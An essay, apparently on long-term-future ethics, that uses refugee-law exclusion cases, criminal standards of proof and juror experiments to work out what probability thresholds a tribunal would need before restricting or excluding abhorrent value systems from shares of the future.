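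The fact that eight of the ten worst atrocities involved fanaticism does not mean that eight in ten fanatical movements commit atrocities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one regime in a thousand commits an atrocity on this scale, that 80 percent of those regimes are fanatical, and that 10 percent of all other regimes are. Learning that a regime is fanatical then multiplies the odds of an atrocity by eight, which raises the probability from 0.1 percent to about 0.8 percent. That is well above the lowest suffering-focused threshold but far below the pluralist's 15 percent. The true danger could be higher, because a regime that controlled a galaxy could do things that no army has ever made possible.

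A movement's own record deserves more weight than the records of others with the same label, both because it is more relevant and because counting it can deter bad conduct. Enoch and colleagues note that using a person's past conduct as evidence gives people a reason to avoid acquiring a bad record. Similarly, a movement has a reason not to commit massacres if it knows a tribunal will count them against it. Counting other movements' massacres against it doesn't give it that reason, because it has no control over them.

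## What does the exclusion of refugees show about a middle standard?

Refugee law also has to decide how much someone's membership of a violent group counts against them, and its standard of proof lies somewhere between suspicion and a criminal conviction. The 1951 Refugee Convention is a treaty under which states protect people who flee persecution. Article 1F takes that protection away from anyone about whom there are "serious reasons for considering" that they have:

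- committed a crime against peace, a war crime or a crime against humanity
- committed a serious non-political crime outside the country of refuge before that country admitted them as a refugee
- acted against the "purposes and principles of the United Nations"

In the 2009 English judgment *Y Al-Sirri v SSHD*, Sedley explained that some states feared in 1951 that people would claim asylum after doing the things that refugees flee. UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, gives two reasons for exclusion in its *Guidelines on International Protection* (2003). The first is that some acts are so grave that the people who commit them don't deserve protection as refugees. The second is that asylum would lose its integrity if criminals used it to avoid answering for their crimes.

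The argument about desert is hard to apply to value systems, because many of their holders will have done nothing to deserve exclusion yet. The argument about integrity fits better, since people might refuse to join any arrangement for sharing the future if it gave torturers a galaxy. But they might also refuse to share with a harmless group that they found disgusting, so this argument needs an independent test of who is abhorrent.

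A state that excludes someone from refugee status can still let them stay on other grounds, and the UN Convention against Torture forbids sending anyone, however guilty, to a country where they risk torture.

### How serious is "serious"?

Yasser Al-Sirri, an Egyptian, arrived in Britain in 1994 and claimed asylum. The government refused him refugee status, though it later accepted that it couldn't send him back to Egypt. It pointed out that he had published a book by an alleged member of a banned organisation, owned material about Osama bin Laden, and moved money in and out of the country. Most importantly, it alleged that he had conspired to murder the Afghan commander Ahmad Shah Masoud in September 2001. A criminal court had already considered that charge and found the evidence as consistent with innocence as with guilt.

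Al-Sirri's lawyers first argued that exclusion required proof beyond reasonable doubt. In the UK Supreme Court they asked for less, that the government should at least have to show that he was more likely guilty than not. Hale and Dyson (2012), in *Al-Sirri v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, gave the court's unanimous answer in five steps:

1. "Serious reasons" is stronger than "reasonable grounds".
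2. The evidence behind those reasons must be "clear and credible" or "strong".
3. "Considering" is stronger than "suspecting", and in the judges' view also stronger than "believing". It requires the decision-maker's considered judgement.
4. The decision-maker need not be satisfied beyond reasonable doubt.
5. There is no need to import a British standard of proof. But if the applicant is more likely innocent than guilty, it is hard to see how there could be serious reasons. In reality, there are unlikely to be serious enough reasons unless guilt is more likely than not.

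In practice, the fifth step sets a minimum probability of guilt of 50 percent, but this minimum is not the test itself. If someone is 55 percent likely to be guilty on thin evidence, the case against them meets the minimum but may still fail the second step.

As with predictions of danger, thin evidence matters mainly when a decision-maker could look for more, so the second step makes most sense as a way to get officials to investigate. In *Rihan v. Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration)*, for instance, a refugee board relied on an Interpol notice alone, although the applicant's wife and his Egyptian lawyer had given evidence that cast doubt on it. The Federal Court judge sent the case back because the board should have examined whether the charges were fabricated.

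Courts elsewhere had read the same four words quite differently, as Hale and Dyson describe:

| Who | What "serious reasons for considering" requires |
|---|---|
| UNHCR's 2003 background note | More than the balance of probabilities |
| Australia, Justice Mathews (1998) | Hard to accept that it always falls below the civil standard |
| Australia, Justice Weinberg (2000) | Strong evidence, which may still fall short of the civil standard |
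| New Zealand | What the words say, without comparisons to other standards |
| Canada (1992) | Less than the balance of probabilities |
| Canada (1994) | "Clear and convincing evidence", not suspicion |
| Germany | As a rule, clear and credible evidence |

These readings imply different cost ratios. Anyone who excludes at a probability below 50 percent is treating a wrongful exclusion as less bad than a wrongful inclusion. That is hard to defend if the person might be a genuine refugee with nowhere else to go. UNHCR argued that the balance of probabilities was too low a standard because it risked excluding such people. But UNHCR also rejects the criminal standard in its guidelines, so it presumably wants a threshold between 50 and 90 percent.

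The New Zealand courts' refusal to compare the Convention's test with other standards of proof avoids false precision, but it leaves officials to decide for themselves how sure to be. One official might exclude a person when 40 percent sure and another only when 80 percent sure, and both could say they were following the Convention's wording.

The ground for exclusion can be as uncertain as the standard of proof. People who worked on the Convention worried that "acts contrary to the purposes and principles of the United Nations" was vague enough to invite abuse, and a word like "abhorrent" would be even vaguer. Hale and Dyson responded by reading the phrase narrowly, to require serious effects on international peace, so that a state can't expand the ground by broadening its own definition of terrorism. UNHCR wants all of Article 1F read restrictively. A tribunal for value systems could likewise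 limit exclusion to a short list of specific plans, such as creating minds in order to torture them.

### Members and contributors

Rachidi Ezokola began working for the government of the Democratic Republic of Congo in 1999 and joined its mission to the United Nations in 2004. When he sought asylum in Canada, the authorities excluded him as an accomplice in that government's crimes. In *Ezokola v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2013), all nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada agreed that he should have a new hearing under a stricter test. Under that test, an accomplice must have made a voluntary, knowing and significant contribution to the group's crime or criminal purpose. Associating with the group or passively going along with what it does isn't enough.

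The Canadian judges gave two reasons, quoted in LawNow. Criminal law doesn't hold people liable for failing to act unless they had a duty to act, and it holds them liable only for their own culpable conduct. Both reasons concern fairness rather than probability, since a rule against guilt by association would apply even if nearly every member of a group had contributed to its crimes. In this respect, the rule resembles the reluctance to convict on purely statistical evidence.

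The Court of Justice of the European Union had reached a similar result three years earlier in two German cases, *Germany v B and Germany v D* (2010). B had fought for Dev Sol, a Turkish armed group, and had killed a fellow prisoner whom he suspected of informing. D had held a senior position in the PKK, a Kurdish armed group. The EU listed both groups as terrorist organisations, but the court ruled that membership of such an organisation can't automatically exclude anyone. Officials have to examine what the individual did. Courthouse News reports that the court did allow them to presume that someone as prominent as D shared responsibility for the group's acts, although they must still look at the person's role and any pressure on them.

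UNHCR would extend that presumption to ordinary members if they joined voluntarily and the group is notoriously violent. The applicant then bears the burden of proof and can rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that they had little influence or that the group had split into factions. This is a sensible way to use a group's record as a starting point, provided that the applicant has a realistic chance to answer. Someone who fled without documents may have no way to prove that they took no part in the violence.

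Suppose a church plans to build a hell. Under the *Ezokola* test, an engineer who designs the hell has made a significant contribution, but a member who only sings in the choir has not. Small donors are harder to judge. If ten million members each knowingly give a few coins, perhaps nobody's contribution is significant, yet together they pay for the whole project. A tribunal could refuse a share to the church as a body but let the donors keep their personal shares, as long as they couldn't pool them again for the same purpose.

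European law has since become somewhat less demanding about individual acts. PILA's *CJEU rules that persons who facilitate terrorist groups can be excluded* (2017) describes the case of Lounani, whom a court had convicted of participating in a terrorist group but not of carrying out any attack. The Court of Justice held that participating in such a group or helping it could be enough for exclusion. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2024/1347* (2024) adopts this view and gives particular importance to a conviction for taking part in a terrorist group or a finding that someone helped lead one.

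This isn't quite guilt by association, since participation is something a person does, but it makes the definition of participation very important. A similar question may soon arise for Russians who refused to fight in Ukraine. In *Fleeing an Illegal War*, Chowdhury (2026) notes that a judgment holding Russia's leaders responsible for aggression wouldn't by itself show that a particular conscript had committed an international crime.

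### Weighing the crime against the consequences

Suppose a man committed an armed robbery years ago and now faces death in his own country because of his religion. UNHCR recommends weighing the gravity of his crime against the consequences of exclusion for him. It does not normally recommend this for crimes against humanity or acts against the purposes of the United Nations, which it considers too heinous.

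The Advocate General who advised the Court of Justice in the cases of B and D also favoured weighing. According to Agence Europe, he thought that officials should check whether the person had other effective protection against being sent back, and that the state could not exclude someone whose only protection from persecution was refugee status.

The court disagreed. It held that officials need not carry out a separate proportionality test, because they already consider all the circumstances when they assess how serious the acts were and how far the person was responsible. The 2024 regulation, which has applied since July 1, 2026, makes this explicit by requiring officials to exclude an applicant once they have established a ground for exclusion, without weighing the crime against the fear of persecution.

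In the model for value systems, that fear is part of *e*, the cost of exclusion, so the regulation requires officials to leave out part of *e*. This does little damage if another law reliably stops the state from sending people back to be killed, but otherwise officials are ignoring what may be the largest cost.

The rule doesn't make exclusion automatic. In April 2025 the Court of Justice considered the case of a man alleging political persecution in Belarus, whom Lithuania had excluded from protection because of a serious crime. According to the EU's asylum agency (EUAA, 2026), the judges said that officials must consider whether someone has already served their sentence. Other relevant factors include how long ago the crime took place, how the person has behaved since and whether they have shown remorse. Serving a sentence doesn't guarantee protection, but officials can't treat someone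 as permanently unworthy of it because of a serious crime without considering their rehabilitation.

The court ruled under the old directive, but the new regulation still requires officials to consider "the situation of that person", so these factors probably remain relevant. They concern whether the applicant still deserves exclusion, while the forbidden weighing concerns what would happen to the applicant afterwards.

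### Undeserving or dangerous

Article 1F is about what people have done. As International Law Observer reports, the Court of Justice held in the cases of B and D that a state can exclude someone who no longer poses any danger. A different part of the Convention, Article 33(2), deals with refugees who threaten the country that took them in, for example because they have committed serious crimes there. (Crimes of that kind are the subject of UNHCR's *Expulsion of refugees involved in committing serious crimes in host countries* (2026).)

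EU law keeps the same division but lets states act against dangerous people more easily. In February 2025 the Court of Justice considered the case of a Moroccan man whom Cyprus had refused refugee status because its counter-terrorism office linked him to a terrorist organisation. The judges held that a state may rely on acts from before the person's arrival, even if those acts wouldn't justify exclusion under Article 1F. The danger also needn't be as serious as the danger required to send him back. But someone who loses their status in this way doesn't stop being a refugee.

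To regard someone as a danger to national security, the 2024 regulation requires only "reasonable grounds", which Hale and Dyson ranked below "serious reasons". This weaker standard comes with a smaller loss, because people who lose their status on this basis keep some of the Convention's rights while they remain in the country, including access to courts and schooling.

Excluding a value system is much more like judging future danger than judging past crimes, because the reason for excluding a group is what it might do with its share. Article 1F concerns past crimes, so the rule about danger would be a better precedent for excluding value systems on middling evidence. But that rule supports restricting a group rather than denying it everything.

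### Which features justify a lower standard?

Losing refugee status is the loss of a benefit, not a punishment, but that label alone doesn't justify a lower standard of proof. The standard should depend on how much harm a mistake does. In refugee law, other protections limit that harm. Al-Sirri, for example, lost the security of refugee status but stayed in Britain on a series of six-month permits.

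The threshold for exclusion depends heavily on how often those protections fail. Suppose that, when they work, wrongly refusing refugee status is exactly as bad as wrongly granting it, so the threshold is 50 percent. If they fail for one excluded person in a hundred, and the state sends that person back to persecution 50 times as bad as either error, the average harm of a wrongful exclusion rises from 1 to 1.5 and the threshold rises to 60 percent. If they fail for one person in ten, the average harm is 6 and the threshold is 86 percent, close to the criminal standard.

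These figures are based on counting persecution as a harm only when the victim is innocent. If persecuting a guilty person is just as bad, the thresholds are higher. With one failure in a hundred, the threshold is 75 percent. With one in ten, excluding even someone who is certainly guilty does more harm than good. Likewise, the ban on returning people to torture applies no matter how strong the proof against them is.

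A value system left with no share of the future and no say over it would have no such protection. A tribunal that wanted to use a middle standard for the same reason as refugee law would first have to guarantee excluded people some protection, such as safety and enough resources for a decent life.

The opposite mistake also does limited harm in refugee law. A war criminal who wrongly receives refugee status gets a residence permit and perhaps a job, and prosecutors can still charge him. An abhorrent value system that is wrongly included might get control of a galaxy. Harm on that scale could justify a standard of proof far below the criminal one, or even below 50 percent, but nothing in Article 1F supports that argument.

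Incomplete evidence is a poor reason for a lower standard because, as with civil commitment, the difficulty of proving something doesn't make a mistake less harmful. Hale and Dyson mention how much the evidence varies between refugee claims, and a British official would struggle to investigate a killing in Afghanistan. That difficulty is a better reason to ask for more cooperation from the applicant, who may be the only available witness. But UNHCR says that refusing to cooperate doesn't in itself establish guilt, and that officials should not exclude anyone on secret evidence that the person can't challenge.

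A lower standard is somewhat easier to justify for Article 1F because it concerns past acts, under rules that states agreed beforehand. A commander who orders a massacre can know that he is giving up his claim to asylum. Officials also have less room to invent a ground to exclude someone they dislike, so a strict standard is less necessary to guard against abuse. A tribunal for value systems would start without agreed rules. It could partly make up for this by publishing its grounds before anyone applied for a share, but it would still be judging most claimants for things they had not done.

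## Should the standard vary with severity, and should it be a number?

In refugee law, a state can act on weaker evidence if the person will keep some of their rights. A tribunal for value systems could take this further and set a separate standard of proof for each restriction it might impose. It would also have to decide whether to state those standards in words, as courts do, or as percentages.

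### One standard for every case

Most courts don't adjust the standard of proof to the stakes. Ross (2023), in *Criminal Proof*, notes that a British civil court uses the same standard, the balance of probabilities, to decide whether a hedge is encroaching on the pavement and whether a child should leave the family home. Criminal courts likewise require the same standard of proof for the theft of a chocolate bar as for murder. In everyday life, though, people want much better reasons for a divorce than for buying a biscuit.

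The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, defended the single civil standard in *Re B* (2008). A teenage girl had accused her stepfather of sexual abuse, and the trial judge couldn't decide whether it had happened. Some lawyers thought graver allegations needed stronger proof. Brenda Hale, who later co-wrote the *Al-Sirri* judgment, answered that neither the seriousness of an allegation nor the seriousness of its consequences should change the standard. The consequences are serious either way, because wrongly finding abuse can break up a family and wrongly finding none can leave a child with an abuser.

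Hale also warned against assuming that serious allegations are always unlikely. An animal in Regent's Park is probably a dog, but one beside the open door of the zoo's lion enclosure may well be a lion. Similarly, if few value systems include plans to build a hell, that should lower the starting probability that a given one does, not raise the standard of proof.

English child-protection law does take severity into account at a later stage. After finding the facts, the court asks whether the child is "likely" to suffer significant harm. Since a 1996 ruling, "likely" has meant a real possibility that nobody could sensibly ignore, given how grave the feared harm is. The court can therefore act on a chance of future harm well below 50 percent, though it must be more than 50 percent sure of what has already happened.

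In *Re B*, the Lords held that courts must treat unproved abuse as if it hadn't happened. A tribunal could copy this rule, but it would throw away information, because a group that was 45 percent likely to have designed a hell would count as having designed none.

### Lillquist's case for a sliding standard

Erik Lillquist, whose illustrative values gave a threshold of 83 percent, argued in 2002 that the criminal standard of proof should vary from case to case. Crimes range from making burglars' tools to murder, and punishments from a fine to death, so some wrong verdicts do more harm than others. Lillquist thinks the vagueness of "reasonable doubt" is useful because it lets jurors choose a threshold that suits the case.

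*Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* describes two tests for choosing between a flexible standard and a fixed one. The first is whether the best standard varies widely between cases, and the second is whether the people deciding are likely to apply a standard far from the best one. A flexible standard is better if the best standard varies widely and the people deciding are unlikely to stray far from it, while a fixed standard is better if the best standard varies little and they are likely to stray far.

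Jellema's hypothetical law, which allows courts to detain violent offenders for up to two years, shows how much the best standard can vary even for one sanction. If a few days of detention might prevent a murder, a missed danger could be ten times as bad as a needless detention, which puts the threshold at 9 percent. If the court would detain someone for two years to prevent an assault that leaves the victim mostly unhurt, the ratio could be reversed, which puts the threshold at 91 percent. Even two-to-one ratios in each direction give thresholds of 33 and 67 percent.

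The second test is harder to apply. Lillquist was optimistic, partly because courts had used a vague standard for so long. *Is Reasonable Doubt Reasonable* (2003) quotes his remark that the lack of controversy implies "we are pretty happy with the way the standard operates". But most wrong verdicts are never discovered, so people could be happy with a standard that works badly.

Pi and colleagues have a stronger objection. If jurors were finding the right standard for each case, those who heard the same case should roughly agree on it. But in mock trials, they interpret "reasonable doubt" as anything from less than 50 percent certainty to 100 percent. Jurors may also adjust the standard for bad reasons. The business-law professor Conklin found that they "ratchet up" reasonable doubt to acquit defendants they like and "ratchet down" to convict those they don't. A tribunal with the same freedom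 might well raise the standard for excluding familiar religions and lower it for strange ones.

Lillquist considered openly telling jurors to choose the standard themselves, but rejected the idea because lawyers would then argue about which standard to use. Pi and colleagues can't see why such arguments would be bad. A tribunal would do better to hear arguments about its threshold than to choose one in private.

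For value systems, the answer to both of Lillquist's questions is probably yes, and his tests don't cover that case. One solution is a published rule that sets a separate threshold for each restriction before anyone knows which groups it would affect.

### Severity pulls both ways

A heavier restriction raises the threshold for exclusion because it makes a wrongful exclusion worse, while a graver feared harm lowers the threshold because it makes a wrongful inclusion worse. In criminal law, the severity of the restriction and of the harm often rise together, because worse crimes usually bring longer sentences. Pi and colleagues think the best standard might therefore stay within a fairly narrow range.

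The two costs stop rising together once one reaches a ceiling. In Lillquist's example, someone who kills a few people may already face the maximum sentence, so a terrorist who would kill thousands can't receive a heavier one. Above that point, only the cost of a false acquittal keeps rising, so the threshold for conviction falls. Similarly, a value system's holders can't lose more than their whole share and all their influence, however much harm they might do.

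Ross finds it deeply troubling that this reasoning could allow a court to convict someone of murder on weaker evidence than it would need for petty theft. He argues that a guilty verdict blames someone, and that blame requires believing they did it. Suppose you have heard equivocal evidence of sexual wrongdoing and don't believe the accused is guilty. Learning how much harm such offenders do should make you check the evidence again, but it can't by itself justify blaming the accused. It may justify precautions such as keeping your distance, which Ross calls "hedging".

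On this view, the criminal standard should never fall below what rational belief requires, but should rise above it when the punishment is severe. Jurors may already behave this way. Ross cites a study by Anna Bindler and Randi Hjalmarsson of more than 200,000 historical cases, in which convictions for the same crimes rose markedly after the abolition of the death penalty and penal transportation. Jurors might have been acquitting to protest harsh punishments rather than because they demanded more proof, but Ross notes that the death penalty had wide public support at the time.

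Much of a tribunal's treatment of value systems would be hedging. It could reduce a group's share because of a 30 percent chance of disaster without believing or declaring that the group was abhorrent. It could then lower the threshold for graver harms without violating Ross's principle. To condemn the group as well, it would need enough evidence to believe the accusation.

### A ladder of restrictions

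Suppose that an abhorrent system with a full share and full voting rights would do 100 units of harm. A tribunal can restrict a system in three steps. It can remove the system's vote on one question, such as whether anyone may create minds in order to punish them. It can also cut the share to a fifth, and finally it can take the rest. With invented costs, the thresholds are:

| Step | Extra loss if the system is acceptable | Extra harm prevented if it is abhorrent | Threshold for taking the step |
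|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of one vote | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Share cut to a fifth | 20 | 60 | 25% |
| No share at all | 60 | 20 | 75% |

Each threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the harm prevented. The harm prevented is net of any harm the restriction itself does when the system is abhorrent. The last step causes the largest loss for an acceptable system because its holders may need the last fifth for a decent life, whereas the other four fifths add less to what they can do.

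If the tribunal could choose only between a full share and nothing, the total loss would be 81, the total harm prevented would be 100, and the threshold would be 45 percent. A system that was 60 percent likely to be abhorrent would lose its whole share, at an expected cost of 32. On the ladder, it keeps a fifth of its share, at an expected cost of 20. The ladder is harsher on systems that are less likely to be abhorrent. A system at 10 percent would lose nothing under the all-or-nothing rule, but under the ladder it would lose a vote.

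Jellema reports that the legal scholar Christopher Slobogin would allow detention only if no milder measure could reduce the risk enough. The ladder has a similar effect, because each step must be justified by the extra harm it prevents.

Changing the severity of the feared harm changes every threshold. If the harm were ten times as great at each step, the thresholds would fall from 5, 25 and 75 percent to 0.5, 3 and 23 percent. If the losses to an acceptable system were also ten times as great, the thresholds would return to their original values. If the harm stayed the same and only the loss at the last step tripled, perhaps because nobody could ever reverse a total exclusion, the threshold for that step would rise from 75 to 90 percent.

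Some legal scholars want criminal courts to scale punishment to the strength of the evidence. Fisher, in *Conviction Without Conviction*, challenges the rule that a defendant just below the standard of proof gets no punishment while one just above it gets the full amount. Teichman (2018), in *Convicting with Reasonable Doubt*, sets out the advantages of grading penalties this way. Many people would find it unjust to give someone half a sentence for a crime they only might have committed, since punishment is supposed to be deserved. Restricting a value system is a precaution, which doesn't have to be deserved, so grading suits value systems better than it suits criminal defendants.

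Still, the ladder would restrict a lot of harmless groups. If the tribunal's probabilities were accurate, at least three quarters of the systems that are between 5 and 25 percent likely to be abhorrent would be acceptable, and all of them would lose a vote. That may be tolerable while the loss is as small as 1. But a hostile tribunal could divide total exclusion into a hundred small restrictions and justify each at 5 percent. To prevent this, the tribunal should have to judge each new restriction with the earlier ones already in place. Once the earlier restrictions have prevented most of the harm, a further one has little left to prevent, so its threshold rises.

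### What jurors do with words and numbers

A ladder works only if the people applying it can tell its standards apart. In 1985, the psychologists Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton published experiments that tested whether jurors can do this. Their mock jurors considered the same case under different definitions of the standard of proof. Some definitions used legal language and others used percentages. Pi and colleagues report how often the jurors found against the defendant:

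| Standard | Defined in words | Defined by a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | 31% | 66% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 38% | 52% |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 43% | 31% |

When the standard of proof was defined as a percentage, jurors returned fewer verdicts against the defendant as the standard rose, as intended. Legal definitions made no significant difference, and the small differences were in the wrong direction. In another experiment, Kagehiro and Stanton gave jurors both kinds of definition together, but this didn't solve the problem. Jurors treated reasonable doubt as a weaker standard than clear and convincing evidence, perhaps because the legal words came first.

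Pi and colleagues emphasise that stating the criminal standard as a percentage protected defendants better. However, stating the lowest standard as a percentage more than doubled the verdicts against them. Numbers make a strict standard stricter in practice and a lenient one more lenient, so a group facing the pluralist's threshold of 15 percent might be safer if the tribunal expressed that threshold in vague words.

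These were mock trials, and Ross warns that they may not reflect what real juries do. But judges also disagree about what the words mean. In *United States v. Fatico* (1978), Judge Jack Weinstein had to decide how much proof a court needed before it could treat a man as a member of organised crime when sentencing him. He surveyed fellow judges in his district, and their figures for "beyond a reasonable doubt" ranged from 76 to 95 percent. On Kaplan's formula, the judge who said 95 percent gives a false conviction six times as much weight, relative to a false acquittal, as the judge who said 76 percent.

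A larger survey of judges by C.M.A. McCauliff, published in 1982, found an average of about 90 percent. Fifty-six said exactly 90 percent, but one said 50 percent and 21 said 100 percent, which would make it almost impossible to convict anyone if courts took it literally.

Judges deciding on short psychiatric commitments disagreed even more, with thresholds from 1 to 56 percent in Monahan and Silver's survey. One reason may be that "dangerous" lacks the long history and famous ratio that anchor "reasonable doubt"; "abhorrent" has no history in court at all.

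Pi and colleagues therefore want judges to tell jurors to convict only if they are more than, say, 91 percent certain of guilt. The judge would derive the figure from the ratio that the state's courts had endorsed. Pi and colleagues collected such ratios from American courts so that lawyers could test the idea. Courts have so far been unwilling. In 1887, for example, Indiana's highest court held that a trial judge had been right not to tell the jury that it was better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

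Jurors might not apply the figure accurately, but Pi and colleagues think courts could correct for a predictable bias. If jurors told to use 80 percent actually used 72, a court that wanted 80 could ask for 89. This would work only until jurors learned about the adjustment.

### The case against a figure

Laurence Tribe raised the best-known objections to numbers in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971). One is that a numerical standard would encourage lawyers to use statistics that jurors misunderstand. If killers were slightly more likely than other people to be left-handed, for example, a juror might give far too much weight to a defendant's left-handedness. Pi and colleagues reply that experts and opposing lawyers can correct such mistakes, that statistics are already common in trials, and that a court could ban statistical evidence and still define its standard as a percentage.

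Tribe also feared that asking jurors to think in probabilities would make them start with an estimate of the defendant's guilt, which would weaken the presumption of innocence. But jurors may rely on a starting estimate even if they never mention it, and making it explicit lets the judge reject an estimate based on race or religion.

Tribe's objection about respect is harder to answer. A state that sets the standard at 91 percent announces that it will knowingly convict some innocent people. Tribe thought that insisting on the greatest certainty reasonably attainable shows respect for the accused, even if courts still make mistakes. Pi and colleagues answer that few defendants would mind the insult if it improved their chances of acquittal. That is probably true of defendants facing a strict standard, but it would be little comfort to a religious community that lost its vote because of a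 published threshold of 5 percent.

Finally, Tribe worried that "the precision of decimal points" would make jurors see their task as mechanical. A tribunal could easily do the same, debating whether a group was 74 or 76 percent likely to be abhorrent when no evidence could distinguish the two.

Pardo raises a related objection to Laudan's hope for a standard that would produce a chosen ratio of errors, calling its precision an illusion. If a judge could tell exactly whether the evidence met the standard, a jury would have almost nothing left to decide. If the judge couldn't, the errors wouldn't follow the chosen ratio.

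A stated threshold doesn't guarantee any ratio, so the objection is weaker against it. People who can't tell 74 percent from 76 can usually tell 5 percent from 75, and the steps on the ladder are that far apart.

### Hidden disagreement or false precision?

A tribunal would use a threshold and a probability that a particular value system is abhorrent, and it should treat the two numbers differently. The threshold follows from a judgement about how bad each kind of error would be, so judges can state it exactly without claiming to have measured anything. The probability is a claim about the world, and the evidence for it will usually be poor.

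Hidden disagreement is the greater danger in setting the threshold. The threshold is 0.1 percent on the suffering-focused view, 15 percent on the pluralist view, and 85 percent on one version of the rights-based view. Three judges who held these views could all sign a statement that "only clearly abhorrent systems" should lose their shares, and then disagree about almost every case. If they had to state a number, they would at least see what they disagreed about before they excluded anyone.

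False precision is worse for the probability. The tribunal should give a rough range and its reasons, which will often be enough to choose from a ladder of restrictions. If it thinks a system is between 30 and 60 percent likely to be abhorrent, a smaller share is the right restriction anywhere in that range. A range of 15 to 35 percent crosses the threshold of 25 percent, so the tribunal might look for more evidence. But even if the true figure were at one end of that range, choosing the wrong one of the two neighbouring restrictions would add only 8 to the expected loss, on a scale where the full harm is 100.

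Jellema notes that experts often tell courts that someone is "high risk" without giving a probability, and that courts almost always respond by intervening. Whoever decides what counts as high risk therefore in effect sets the standard. The designers of one risk-assessment tool made it err towards overestimating risk because they thought underestimating it was the worse mistake. Advisers to a tribunal should report a probability and leave the threshold to the judges.

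A numerical standard of proof can't settle what "abhorrent" means. Lee (2016), in *Reasonable Doubt and Moral Elements*, argues that the law is wrong to require proof beyond reasonable doubt of every element of a crime, including the moral ones. A tribunal could avoid some of the difficulty by asking about specific acts. People who disagree about whether a religion is abhorrent might still agree on how likely its followers are to create minds in order to torture them.

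### Ranges and lists

A range is a compromise between a single figure and a vague phrase. Elisabeth Stoffelmayr and Shari Diamond suggest giving jurors a range such as 87 to 92 percent and letting them choose within it according to the costs of error in the case. This works when the costs vary only a little. If they vary a lot, the range has to be wide, and Jellema points out that a range of 9 to 91 percent would give jurors no useful guidance and even 33 to 67 percent would give very little. Separate ranges for the three steps on the ladder would be more helpful, for example 3 to 8 percent for the loss of a vote and 70 to 80 percent for the loss of everything.

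Another compromise is to explain a standard by comparing it with others. *Instructing Jurors on Reasonable Doubt*, for example, defines the criminal standard in relation to the lower ones. Comparison should help people put the standards in the right order, but it doesn't show how far apart they are. Wording alone may not even convey the order, since Kagehiro found in a later study that "very likely" and "extremely likely" produced essentially the same verdicts.

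A court can also list what the decision should depend on. Under one American instruction, jurors deciding whether someone is "likely" to reoffend should consider the seriousness of the threatened harm, how certain it is, and whether intervention could prevent it. A list like this discourages irrelevant reasons, such as dislike of a particular social group. But it doesn't weight the factors, so judges using the same list could still choose very different thresholds. For value systems, a list would work better as a check on a numerical threshold than as a replacement for one. Judges could use the list when setting the threshold for each restriction, and publish the error costs they assumed.

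The rule also needs a time limit. Slobogin wants lawmakers to specify what kind of crime the state is predicting and over what period, and the period matters a lot for the long-term future. Suppose a group has a one in a thousand chance of starting to do something abhorrent in any given century. Over the next thousand years, the chance is about 1 percent, too low for any step on the ladder. Over 140,000 years, it passes 75 percent, so a tribunal that asked whether the group would ever do it would take away the group's entire share.

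## What happens to errors over very many decisions?

Small chances of a mistake add up over many decisions, as small chances of harm do. Suppose each decision about an acceptable system has an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly excluding it. The chance of making no such mistake in n decisions is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of at least one wrongful exclusion is 63 percent after 100 decisions and over 99 percent after 500.

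*Measuring Innocence* (Zalman and Norris, 2021) describes a calculation by Daniel Benson and colleagues, who judged that 10 of the 1,071 people sentenced to death in Texas since 1972 were innocent, a rate of 0.93 percent. Applying that rate to the state's 486 executions, they found a 99 percent chance that Texas had executed at least one innocent person. This assumes that the people executed were as likely to be innocent as everyone sentenced to death, although courts often reduce the sentence when they doubt someone's guilt. Even at a fifth of the 0.93 percent rate, the chance would be about 60 percent.

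### One system, many reviews

Suppose a tribunal repeatedly reviews an acceptable value system, and a single adverse finding excludes it permanently. If each review has a 1 percent chance of a mistake, the system has a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 reviews. If the reviews were yearly, about one acceptable system in 23,000 would last a thousand years.

This happens because the tribunal treats each review as a fresh trial. Ninety-nine clean reviews are evidence that a system is acceptable, and the judges at the hundredth should consider them. With a base rate of 10 percent and a cost ratio of ten, the tribunal needs a likelihood ratio above 90 to exclude a system. If it keeps a running total of all the evidence, favourable and unfavourable, an acceptable system has at most a 1 in 90 chance of ever reaching that ratio, however many reviews it faces. This follows from an inequality that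 Jean Ville proved in 1939.

The guarantee holds only if the judges weigh the evidence correctly and the value system stays the same. For example, a church that has replaced its whole council since its last review needs a partly new review.

### Why a million cases don't need a stricter standard

It is tempting to conclude that a tribunal with more cases needs a stricter standard of proof. If costs simply add up, it doesn't. Counting a wrongful inclusion as 1 and a wrongful exclusion as K, the expected total cost is

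(sum of (1 − p) × K over all excluded systems) + (sum of p over all included systems)

where p is the probability that each system is abhorrent. Moving one system from one group to the other changes only that system's term, so the tribunal gets the lowest total by choosing the cheaper option in each case. With a cost ratio of ten, excluding a system that is 80 percent likely to be abhorrent has an expected cost of 2, and including it has an expected cost of 0.8. For a million such systems, the costs are 2 million and 0.8 million, and inclusion is still better.

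The 63 percent chance of at least one mistake is therefore no reason to change the threshold. It would matter if the first wrongful exclusion did all the damage and later ones did none. A large number of cases does make better evidence more valuable, since a test developed once could improve every decision.

### When costs don't add up

Suppose each acceptable system adds 1 to the value of the future, but a single abhorrent one would destroy everything. If *m* systems already have shares and none of them is abhorrent, the future is worth *m* without the next claimant. Admitting the claimant makes it worth *m* + 1 if the claimant is acceptable and nothing otherwise. The tribunal should exclude the claimant if (1 − p) × (m + 1) is less than *m*, which means

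**exclude if p > 1 / (m + 1)**

The possibility that an earlier admission has already ruined everything makes no difference, because this decision wouldn't matter then.

| Systems already admitted | Threshold for excluding the next |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 999 | 0.1% |

The threshold falls as the tribunal admits more claimants, because there is more to lose. If every claimant is 1 percent likely to be abhorrent, the tribunal does best on average by stopping after it admits 99. The chance that at least one of those 99 is abhorrent, and everything is lost, is then 63 percent. Many people would find that reckless. Those who think ten good systems would achieve nearly all the possible value should stop much sooner.

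This case is more realistic if one system could reach all the others. A group confined to its own galaxy could do terrible things there without destroying the rest.

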